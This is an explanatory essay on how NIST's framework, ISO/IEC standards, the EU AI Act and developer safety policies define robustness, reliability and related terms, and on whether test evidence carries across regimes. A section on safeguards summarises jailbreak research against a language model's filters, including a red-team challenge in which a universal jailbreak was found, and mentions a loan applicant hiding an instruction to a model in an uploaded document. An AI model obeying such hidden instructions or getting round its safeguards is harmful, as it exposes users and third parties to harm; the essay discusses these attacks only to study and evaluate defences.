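# Robustness, transparency and safety across AI standards: what each regime means and whether compliance carries over

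## The four kinds of document and how to compare a word across them

AI standards and regulation are the laws, technical norms and guidance for building, selling and using artificial intelligence (AI). The four most important sets in Europe and the United States are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), the European Union's AI Act, and the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Each is a regime, meaning a set of rules or guidance with its own terms and way of checking compliance.

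The words "robustness", "transparency" and "safety" appear in all four kinds of document. A company that has paid for a robustness test under one regime can sometimes reuse the result under another. Whether it can depends on what "robustness" means in each document, who writes the document, whether anyone has to follow it, what sort of thing it governs, and who checks compliance.

### What each regime governs

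NIST, a US government agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed the agency to write it in a 2020 law, and NIST held workshops and took public comment on several drafts. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It sets out a process for managing risk, with four core functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities across the organisation), map (identify a particular system's setting and risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (act on them). It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "accountable and transparent". NIST issues no certificate, so an organisation that claims to follow the framework judges its own compliance, unless a customer or regulator asks to see the records.

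ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution. A joint subcommittee created in 2017 writes their AI standards, two of which matter most for comparing terms. The first, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), defines vocabulary for use in other standards and in communication between interested parties. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it without modification in June 2023, and their national members had until December to adopt it too and withdraw any conflicting national standard. That duty falls on standards bodies, so a software company can ignore ISO/IEC 22989 without breaking any rule. The second, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how an organisation manages AI. An independent certification body can audit an organisation against it and issue a certificate, which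 covers the organisation's processes but not its products.

Standards of this sort are voluntary until a contract or a law requires them. Davenport (2025), who convenes one of the European working groups on AI standards, illustrates this with the British car seat belt in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. The British Standards Institution published a specification for belts in 1960. Belts with an approval mark became compulsory in the front seats of new cars in 1966, and drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. This order, with the technical text first and legal force later, is common enough that anyone who holds a certificate should ask whether the standard behind it has legal force yet.

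The AI Act was written as law. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable with updates to October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. General-purpose models can be used for many tasks, and include the large language models behind chatbots. The heaviest technical duties concern high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, include credit scoring, CV-sorting software, exam scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring.

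Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, which uses the system in the course of its work. For many high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system before sale. For others, an independent assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, has to take part. National market surveillance authorities can intervene afterwards, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

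A developer framework is a policy in which an AI company says which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy applies to the company's models. The company writes the policy, can rewrite it, and mostly checks its own compliance, sometimes inviting outside testers. The policy binds the company only as far as a statute or contract makes it enforceable. The US federal government has shown little interest in making these policies binding. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president advocated working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

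All four regimes can apply to one piece of software. Suppose a bank sells a credit-scoring system that it built on another company's large language model. The bank may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI and keep AI RMF records of how it handled the risks. The scoring system is high-risk under the AI Act, and the language model was tested under its developer's framework. The four sets of evidence concern an organisation, a process, a system and a model, so "safe" describes a different thing in each.

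### The position in December 2026

In 2026 the Council and the European Parliament amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules moved back, partly because the European standards that would help providers show compliance were late. The European Parliament's briefing gives this sequence:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
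| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance; penalties, though without fines yet for providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition that the Omnibus added, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August 2026 |
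| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I) |

So in December 2026 the bank in the example has no legal duty yet to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. If it says that its scoring system "complies with the AI Act on robustness", it can only mean that it expects to comply in a year's time. Older material can mislead readers about the date. Davenport's slides, from September 2025, give 2 August 2026 as the date the Act generally takes effect. That date still holds for the Act as a whole, but the high-risk requirements, which most providers worry about, now apply later.

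NIST is also revising version 1.0 of its framework, according to its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*. Part of the reason is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Robustness, transparency and safety are not on that list, but the passages on them could still change, so a compliance file should record which version it relies on. For now that is version 1.0, which Saxton (2026) was still using on 10 November 2026 in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a one-person project that maps 72 items of the framework to a separate set of controls. NIST has also been extending the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

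### Definitions, requirements and guidance

A definition fixes what a word means, whereas a requirement obliges somebody to do something. People who want to use evidence from one regime in another often stop too early, when they have found a matching definition but have not compared the requirements.

NIST's glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), defines terms but imposes no requirements. It was written to give organisations that use the AI RMF and similar approaches a common language. A company can use its terms correctly or incorrectly, but cannot comply with it. The same is true of ISO/IEC 22989. Davenport's slides list that document as a technical report, a class of publication that contains no requirements. Its title page reads "International Standard", but the mistake is understandable because, although an International Standard can impose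 requirements, the content of this one is that of a dictionary.

"There is an ISO standard for it" can refer to documents of different ranks. In Davenport's account, a technical report describes and defines. A technical specification covers work that is still developing, where the experts hope to agree on a full standard later. An international standard can contain requirements, which are marked by the word "shall". A European standard has the same standing within Europe and is often the international text, with or without changes. A harmonised standard is a European standard that also has a legal effect under EU law.

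Even in a full standard, only some sentences are binding. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and much of the remaining text is explanation. Davenport shows both binding and non-binding text in ISO/IEC 23282, a draft standard for evaluating language software. Anyone who reports a BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one, "shall" state the maximum sequence length, the treatment of upper and lower case, and several other settings. The draft also gives guidance on interpreting the scores, but this is not a requirement. Readers usually perceive translations that score above 40 as high quality, and output that scores below 10 hardly counts as translation. A developer whose system scores 8 can therefore meet the requirement by reporting every setting, and can truthfully say the system was "evaluated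 in accordance with the standard" even though its translations are useless.

### Six questions to put to a term

Davenport also gives an example of a good requirement, again about seat belts. A belt clip shall not open under a stated force, however the force divides between the two straps, and the test is to apply that force. Readers can find everything they need in the requirement or close by. AI documents seldom come near this. The practical way to compare a word across them is to look in each text for the same pieces of information.

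1. A property of what? In the seat belt case, a clip. In AI it may be a model, a complete system, an organisation's process or even a document.
2. Against what? The clip has to withstand a pull. An AI system may have to withstand a perturbation, which is a change in its input or surroundings, accidental or hostile. It matters a great deal which changes count.
3. To what level? A force in newtons settles the matter. "Appropriate" and "sufficient", which are common in AI texts, leave someone to settle it later.
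4. For whose benefit? The belt protects the person wearing it. Article 13 of the AI Act requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, so its direct beneficiary is the bank that uses a scoring system. The applicant whom the bank turns down is somebody else.
5. Shown by what evidence? It could be a test result, a written procedure, an auditor's report or a signed statement.
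6. Judged by whom? The maker, a customer, a certification body, a public authority or a court may have the last word.

If the answers are the same for two texts, the texts mean the same thing in practice, even if their wording differs. If one answer differs, the evidence may still carry over in part. For example, a test on a model can support a claim about the system around it if someone also tests the rest of the system. If a text contains no answer, the comparison remains unresolved, which is itself a finding.

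The question about evidence needs care because a system can pass a test without having the property being tested. Davenport mentions "Dieselgate", in which carmakers in effect programmed vehicles to recognise the test track, and notes that language examiners set unseen translations to guard against the same problem. Two regimes can therefore share a definition and a level but differ in how strongly a pass shows that a system has the property.

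### How the terms come apart

Mismatches between regimes come in several kinds, and they are not equally dangerous.

One word can stand for two concepts, as Davenport's example shows for "accuracy". Suppose 10,000 people are tested for a cancer that 100 of them have. A test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong 100 times, an error rate of 1%. A test that catches every real case but raises a false alarm for 2% of the healthy people is wrong 198 times, an error rate of 1.98%. The first test is statistically more accurate, even though it never detects cancer. In its request for standards under the AI Act, the Commission defined accuracy more widely, as a system's capability to perform its intended task, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report 99% accuracy without showing anything about accuracy in the Commission's sense. This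 is the most dangerous kind of mismatch, because readers who see the same word have no reason to suspect that its meaning has changed.

Two words can also stand for one concept. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order covers federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents. It uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems as the old one, and existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. NIST now uses both terms. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which had a different title until the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, while a draft report on attacks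 against AI systems from NIST (2026) uses "SI systems" throughout. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

Having two words for one concept is usually harmless once someone has noticed it, and a reader who knows about the order won't be misled here. But "superintelligence" also has a second meaning. Giella notes that AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A reader who applies the federal meaning to a developer framework, or the developers' meaning to a NIST report, will confuse two different concepts.

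Sometimes two documents share a definition but differ in what they require. NIST describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It adapted this wording from ISO/IEC 22989 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI Act's definition is very similar. A bank's credit-scoring model is an AI system under both NIST's framework and the AI Act. NIST's framework is voluntary, whereas the AI Act will impose a long list of duties from December 2027. The shared definition is useful because nobody has to argue about what is in scope, but the bank can infer very little from it about what it has to do.

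A regime may also leave a term undefined. The AI Act's list of definitions has no entry for robustness, although providers of high-risk systems will have to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness against which they have tested the system. A definition borrowed from ISO/IEC or NIST may turn out to match the Act's meaning, but anyone who relies on one should record that it is a guess.

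Finally, two regimes may put the same matter under different headings. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body whose guidelines preceded the Act, made robustness one of three components of trustworthy AI, alongside lawfulness and ethics. NIST treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable", and none of its seven characteristics has "robust" in its name. A reader who searches only the headings will conclude that NIST left it out. Reading the text under each heading prevents this mistake, which usually wastes time or leads the reader to report a gap that doesn't exist.

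### The method at work on "reliability"

Reliability, the word in that NIST heading, is a good test case because an official document gives two definitions of it. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives an EU source and a US source for many of its 65 terms, followed by an agreed wording. For reliability, the EU source is the High-Level Expert Group, which considers a system reliable if it "behaves as expected", even on novel inputs it has not been trained or tested on. The US source is an OECD definition, which describes reliability as the closeness of initial estimated values to subsequent ones.

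| Question | EU source | US source |
|---|---|---|
| A property of what? | The behaviour of an AI system | A set of estimated values |
| Against what? | Inputs that are new to the system | Later estimates |
| To what level? | "As expected", with no figure and no indication of whose expectation counts | "Closeness", with no figure |
| For whose benefit? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shown by what evidence? | Not stated; tests on fresh inputs would fit | Not stated; repeated estimates would fit |
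| Judged by whom? | Not stated | Not stated |

The top two rows describe two different concepts. The OECD wording reads like the vocabulary of official statistics, where an agency publishes a first estimate of economic growth, for example, and revises it later. In that vocabulary, an estimate is accurate if it is close to the truth and reliable if it is close to its later revisions. The list's entry for accuracy supports that reading, since its US source is also the OECD and refers to the true values that "the statistics were intended to measure".

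An invented example shows how far apart the meanings are. The bank's model estimates the chance of default for 1,000 loan applicants in January, then scores the same applications again in March. The average absolute difference between an applicant's two estimates, one simple measure of closeness, is 0.2 percentage points, which is an excellent result in the OECD's sense. In April the bank opens its loans to self-employed people, who were absent from the model's training and test data. The model predicts that 4% of them will default, and 12% do. By the expert group's definition the system is unreliable, assuming the bank expected its estimates to hold for the new customers. The March exercise could not have revealed this, because it compared the model's estimates with each other and not with actual defaults. A model that gave every applicant a 5% chance of default both times would have had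 an average difference of zero.

A system can also behave as expected on new inputs when its later values are far from the initial ones. Suppose a recession begins and the bank updates the model, raising the average estimate for the January applicants from 4% to 7%. If new applicants default at about the rate the updated model predicts, the system is reliable in this sense. Neither kind of reliability implies the other, so a report that shows one is no evidence for the other.

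The experts took the agreed definition word for word from the EU source, so a company with only repeated-estimate evidence has nothing that meets it. The US column of this list gives the OECD's wording, which is not what NIST's framework means by "reliability". NIST took its definition from an ISO/IEC vocabulary, where reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This third concept is closer to the expert group's than to the OECD's because it concerns performance, but it covers only "given conditions", while the expert group's extends to "novel inputs". A system could run for years without failure under the conditions its maker specified and still go wrong on the first unfamiliar case. The bank would need its April figures for the expert group's definition, and for NIST's it would need a record of failures over time and a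 statement of the conditions in which they did or did not occur.

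## What each regime means by robustness

NIST's definition of reliability applies only under specified conditions. Robustness, which NIST places under the same heading, concerns what happens when those conditions change. All four regimes share this basic meaning but disagree about which changes count, and in particular whether attacks do.

### ISO/IEC and NIST: one definition, one changed word

ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". According to a source note under the entry, the wording comes from ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, where the definition has "any circumstances" instead of "a variety of circumstances".

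Read literally, the ISO/IEC 22989 definition requires a system to work equally well under any circumstances, which no real system does, whereas "a variety" in TS 5723 could mean two. A tester who shows that a credit-scoring model works on both weekday and weekend applications has arguably met the TS 5723 definition but is far from meeting the ISO/IEC 22989 one. In practice the difference is smaller, because a test under either definition covers only the circumstances that someone chose to test. Neither definition helps with that choice, and nobody can check a claim of robustness unless it lists the circumstances tested.

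NIST uses the TS 5723 definition of robustness. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* lists it alongside the definition in Japan's AI guidelines for business, which is nearly the same but adds a clause about avoiding seriously wrong decisions on unrelated events. The Japanese guidelines put robustness under safety, whereas NIST puts it under "valid and reliable". NIST also expects a robust system in an unexpected setting to perform in ways that keep potential harm to people low, so the harm caused by errors matters as well as any fall in accuracy. Five extra errors in a hundred may be tolerable if they send healthy patients for a second scan, but intolerable if they are missed tumours.

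NIST mostly covers attacks under another heading, "secure and resilient", where it discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong. It describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, which overlaps heavily with robustness. An attack test may therefore appear under either heading in a company's AI RMF records, so a reader looking for one needs to check both.

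*Software engineering* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023), the quality model for AI systems, changes a different part of the definition. It treats robustness as a matter of degree, namely how far an AI system keeps up its "functional correctness under any circumstances". Functional correctness means giving the right results with the precision needed. A chatbot that takes a minute to answer when the servers are busy, but still answers correctly, performs worse in the everyday sense without losing functional correctness.

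ISO/IEC 25059 is also more explicit about the circumstances, which include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference and environmental conditions. Resistance to attack is therefore part of robustness, which is in turn part of reliability. According to a note in the standard, AI systems don't usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. "Any circumstances" is thus an ideal, and "degree" allows for systems that fall short of it. The definition seems stable, since CEN's *Software engineering*, the European edition of a draft revision on which voting closed on 12 March 2026, repeats it word for word.

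### How the ISO/IEC 24029 series makes the definition testable

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition and all large language models. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness testing under the AI Act, summarises the report's three families of method. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops compared with performance on an undisturbed reference set. Formal methods provide mathematical proofs but require restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

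Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which covers formal methods, distinguishes demonstrating robustness from proving it. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance as conditions vary, but a sample always leaves out some inputs. A formal method might prove that no change below a given size alters the label a classifier gives to an image. The proof covers every change below that size, including those nobody thought to test, but does not cover larger ones.

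Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO/IEC listed the vote on it as closed. It is the most useful of the three for comparing evidence because it sets out what a tester must record. The draft put to the vote (ISO/IEC, 2025) begins with "any circumstances" and then narrows this by defining a domain, the range of inputs that a system is intended to process. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that range, and out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions beyond it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a bad microphone is an in-domain problem and an Austrian speaker is an out-of-domain one. A change in proportions can also take a system out of its domain. If the designers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of speakers are men, overall accuracy may shift even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

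This draft classifies adversarial robustness as a kind of in-domain robustness. The slightly altered inputs that attackers submit usually still look like ordinary ones, even though attacks are not part of the intended use.

The draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain, state whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside that domain, and set a threshold before the test. The organisation then measures how much performance drops between normal and abnormal conditions. If the drop is lower than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. Another method is to count failed cases. For example, a tester might swap neighbouring letters in a thousand sentences to imitate typing errors and record how often the system's output changes. The draft also requires testers to consider each perturbation separately whenever possible and to try meaningful combinations.

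The weak point of the ISO/IEC 24029-3 method is that each organisation sets its own threshold. It chooses the threshold based on the task, the domain and existing good practice, and must justify the choice in its documents. One company could allow a drop of 2 percentage points and another a drop of 20, and both could report that their system is robust. Readers of such a report need the threshold and the list of perturbations more than the conclusion that the system is robust.

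The draft has two further limits that matter when one party relies on another's evidence. It applies only to neural networks, so it does not cover a bank's credit model built from decision trees. A result may also no longer hold after deployment, because engineers often move a finished model to different hardware or reduce its numerical precision to cut running costs. The draft recommends checking whether the changed model still meets the thresholds that the original met, so a laboratory's report on the full model is weak evidence about the compressed version a customer uses.

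### Article 15: faults on one side, attacks on the other

The AI Act doesn't define robustness, so readers have to infer its meaning from what the Act requires. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full provision below a summary that isn't legally binding and omits some of the qualifications. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figure. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards still being drafted are supposed to add detail.

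Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur in the system or its environment, particularly through interaction with people or other systems. At the bank from the previous section, a database might return a blank for an applicant's income, or a clerk might enter a yearly salary in the box for a monthly one. Providers must take technical and organisational measures against such problems. These may include redundancy, such as a backup system that takes over when the main one fails.

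The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the bank's model learns from the loans the bank grants, and wrongly rates applicants from one district as bad risks. The bank lends to few of them, so it collects little of the evidence that would correct the mistake, and the next version repeats it, even though nobody has attacked the system. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any loop that does arise.

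Attacks come under paragraph 5, which concerns cybersecurity.

| | Paragraph 4: robustness | Paragraph 5: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | Errors, faults and inconsistencies; feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities |
| Required resilience | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
| Examples of measures | Redundancy, backup and fail-safe plans | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks |

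ISO/IEC 25059 therefore treats adversarial examples as part of robustness, while the AI Act treats them as part of cybersecurity. A laboratory report titled "robustness assessment" may contain results relevant to both paragraph 4 (robustness) and paragraph 5 (cybersecurity) of Article 15 of the Act. If the laboratory did not test attacks, the report may support a claim under paragraph 4 but provide no evidence for one under paragraph 5.

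The recitals, which explain a law's purpose without imposing duties, make the same distinction. *Recital 75* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, traces robustness problems to limitations in a system or its surroundings, including "unexpected situations". Recital 76, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, is about malicious third parties. Recital 77 covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products. Their providers may use compliance with that law's essential requirements to show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but they still need separate evidence about faults and errors to meet its robustness and accuracy requirements.

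Recital 75 also departs from the ISO/IEC definitions by including, among its examples of robustness measures, a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets an anomaly or leaves its set boundaries. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a system that stops has not maintained its level of performance. Suppose the bank's model refuses to score any application in an unfamiliar format and passes it to a clerk. The model has failed by the wording of ISO/IEC 22989 because it produced no score, but it did what a robust system should do under the recital. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 narrows this gap. Under the draft, an organisation can achieve robustness by handing control to an operator, and the test is then whether the system correctly detects the situations that require this.

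In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the two paragraphs as a division by cause, with unintentional causes under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity. They consider the split artificial. A smudge over one digit of a scanned payslip may come from a dirty scanner or from a forger, but if the pixels are the same, the model makes the same mistake. Machine-learning researchers measure the effect the same way in both cases, by comparing accuracy on clean inputs with accuracy on perturbed ones, and test data seldom record whether a perturbation was intentional.

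The division still has some merit. Attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to a defence, so the two call for different staff and different measures. Redundancy helps when a sensor breaks but does little against a forger whose trick works equally well on the backup. A provider can handle the division by labelling each test with the kind of perturbation it used and citing it under the relevant paragraph, or both.

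Nolte, Rateike and Finck also point to the difference between "as resilient as possible" and plain "resilient". Paragraph 5 seems stricter because it has no qualifier. But "as possible" could require everything technically feasible against faults, and the next sentence of paragraph 5 requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Until a standard or a court settles the point, a provider would be unwise to assume that either paragraph is less strict.

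### Safeguards that hold against users

AI developers often use "robust" more specifically, to mean that a language model's safeguards hold when users try to get round them. The safeguard may be the model's training to refuse certain requests, or a separate filter that screens its inputs and outputs. Researchers call an input that defeats it a jailbreak.

For example, in early 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which tested filters placed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since superseded. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24%.

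Anthropic also invited people to attack an earlier version of the filters. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. In a public challenge in February 2025, which used an updated version and eight questions, four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure measures how the filters performed against a fixed set of attempts, while the challenge tested whether a determined person could get past them at all.

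This is very different from robustness in ISO/IEC 25059, which requires the system to keep producing correct results. Here, the model has to keep refusing dangerous requests, and the aim is to protect people whom a dangerous answer might harm, who may never use the model. A model could meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, it could pass the jailbreak test but misread a third of the payslips that have coffee stains.

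It is less clear where jailbreaks belong under the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. That is close to the developers' meaning, but the passage covers only adversarial robustness, and the paper discusses the rest of the concept elsewhere. Nolte, Rateike and Finck put jailbreaks nearer to cybersecurity. This fits the text of Article 15 better, because paragraph 5, the cybersecurity provision, deals with deliberate interference. The fit is still imperfect, since paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who logs in with a valid account and then talks the system out of its rules is not clearly unauthorised or a third party. A loan applicant who hides an instruction to the model in an uploaded document fits that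 description much more clearly.

A developer's jailbreak results are therefore at most a starting point for the bank. They cover the model and its filters, whereas Article 15 applies to the credit-scoring system. They also tend to cover requests for dangerous knowledge, which loan applicants are unlikely to make.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that disputes of this kind arise because robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. Their paper collects research definitions that differ as much as those in the standards. Some researchers mean that a model tolerates errors in its own parameters, others that a text classifier's output stays the same when words are substituted, and in computer vision the term has even meant plain accuracy on new test data. These definitions all involve stable performance under change. To make this testable, Tamponi and colleagues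 ask for two specifications.

"Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, which depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should reject some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, so the tester should watch precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless. For a shoplifting detector, the priority may be recall, the share of shoplifters it catches, even if that means more false alarms. A perturbation could severely reduce one of these measures without affecting the other.

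"Robustness to what" refers to the set of perturbations a model is meant to withstand. An instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague, because a model may handle variation within one field of application well and fail completely on inputs from another.

The two specifications also fit how developers use the term. In a jailbreak test, the "what" is the refusal of certain requests, and the perturbation is a user's attempt to get around it. Results from different regimes aren't interchangeable, whichever definition is right.

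According to Tamponi and colleagues, the choice of perturbations and tests depends on the use case, the data and the model. A self-driving car needs protection against adversarial attacks, which may hardly matter for a forecast of how a virus will spread. Noise and blur are natural tests for images, as are typing errors and changes of style for text. A model trained on poor data to resist attacks may look more robust than it is if its developers test it only with weak attacks. The model matters too, since batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising the training of neural networks, tends to raise accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack.

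Their best evidence is a comparison of two published medical studies. Both used convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images, to detect disease. In the first, researchers looked for kidney cancer in images of stained tissue, training on data from The Cancer Genome Atlas and testing on data from Aachen. They ran six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each, tried two forms of training meant to improve resistance, and selected 450 image tiles to measure how often an attack caused a wrong answer. In the second, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing on others from the same hospital and on an American collection.

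Both disease detectors, which are similar in design, went through a "robustness test" that compared AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, before and after the change. The change in the kidney study was an attack, so its result doesn't show how much performance the model loses when it moves from one population of patients to another. The tuberculosis study measured that loss but didn't test whether its model withstands tampering. A buyer who needs one of these results therefore can't use the other in its place.

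From this, Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards, which apply to every kind of AI in every sector, are not enough on their own. Such standards leave providers to choose the perturbations, metrics and thresholds, so providers can comply superficially. They also point out that the Commission, in its request for standards, asked for at least a range of technical options that providers can assess in light of a system's purpose. They propose a layered approach in which general standards would fix the principles and terms, and standards for each domain would list the relevant perturbations and ways of testing for them. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended methods, to which providers could propose additions.

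By contrast, the Commission's Joint Research Centre favoured a small number of requirements for all AI systems in a 2024 report, with sector-specific provisions only when strictly necessary. It also wanted the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues, who discuss the report, regard that combination as hardly feasible.

The case for general definitions is stronger than this reply suggests. General standards are cheaper to write and maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge, and the European ones are already late. High-risk uses run from exam scoring to surgery, and writing a separate standard for each would take years. A firm that sells the same document reader to banks, hospitals and courts has good reason to want a single definition of robustness. Detailed lists also let developers build a system that withstands the listed perturbations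 and little else. A general duty to identify the relevant risks at least leaves the provider responsible for perturbations the committee overlooked.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated a month after the paper, is relevant to both positions. It is a general standard, at least for neural networks, and doesn't specify which perturbations a hospital should test. But it requires the hospital's supplier to specify the domain and the threshold in advance and to justify those choices. This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, but not the complaint about arbitrary thresholds. On thresholds, the proposal for domain standards looks right, because only people who know the field can judge how many additional missed tumours are too many.

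### Average case and worst case

Two parties can agree on what should be robust, and to what, but still measure different things, because there are two ways to combine the results. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if a classifier gives the input *x* its correct label *y*, and 0 otherwise. Let *δ* be a perturbation, and let E be the average over the test examples and, where *δ* is random, over its possible values as well.

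Clean accuracy = E[ *c*(*x*, *y*) ]

Average-case robustness = E[ *c*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with *δ* drawn at random from the perturbations expected in use

Worst-case robustness = E[ min *c*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where the minimum runs over every *δ* in an allowed set

Worst-case robustness takes the minimum over perturbations (the "min") instead of the average. If an image has 1,000 equally likely perturbations and just one fools the classifier, the image contributes 0.999 to the average-case figure and 0 to the worst-case figure. Average-case robustness suits accidents, which don't target the classifier's weak points, while worst-case robustness suits deliberate attacks, where someone looks for the one perturbation that works.

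For the same set of perturbations, a system's worst-case score can't be higher than its average-case score, so a good worst-case result carries over to the average case, but not vice versa. Even a good worst-case result doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations outside the set. For example, a classifier that withstands every tiny change to an image may still fail in fog.

Measured worst-case figures need some caution too. An attack test can miss the most damaging perturbations, so its result is an upper limit on worst-case performance, and a better attack could lower it. A formal proof gives a lower limit.

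Suppose a bank uses a classifier to tell genuine scanned payslips from forged ones. The classifier is right on 95% of clean scans, and the bank counts it as robust if its accuracy falls by less than 5 percentage points.

| Test inputs | Accuracy | Points lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 95% | – | Baseline |
| Scans with random noise | 92% | 3 | Pass |
| A mix of 95% clean and 5% attacked scans | 92.25% | 2.75 | Pass |
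| Attacked scans only | 40% | 55 | Fail |

Accuracy on the mix is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%. The classifier does slightly better on a test that includes attacks than on one with noise alone, although it gets most of the attacked scans wrong. Each additional percentage point of attacked scans lowers accuracy by 0.55 points, so the classifier would still pass if the bank raised their share to 9%.

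If 5% of incoming scans are attacks, the mixed figure is the right forecast of overall accuracy, and the bank could use it to plan how many clerks it needs for corrections. But the forgers control the share of attacks. Once they learn that their method fools the classifier six times out of ten, more of them will use it.

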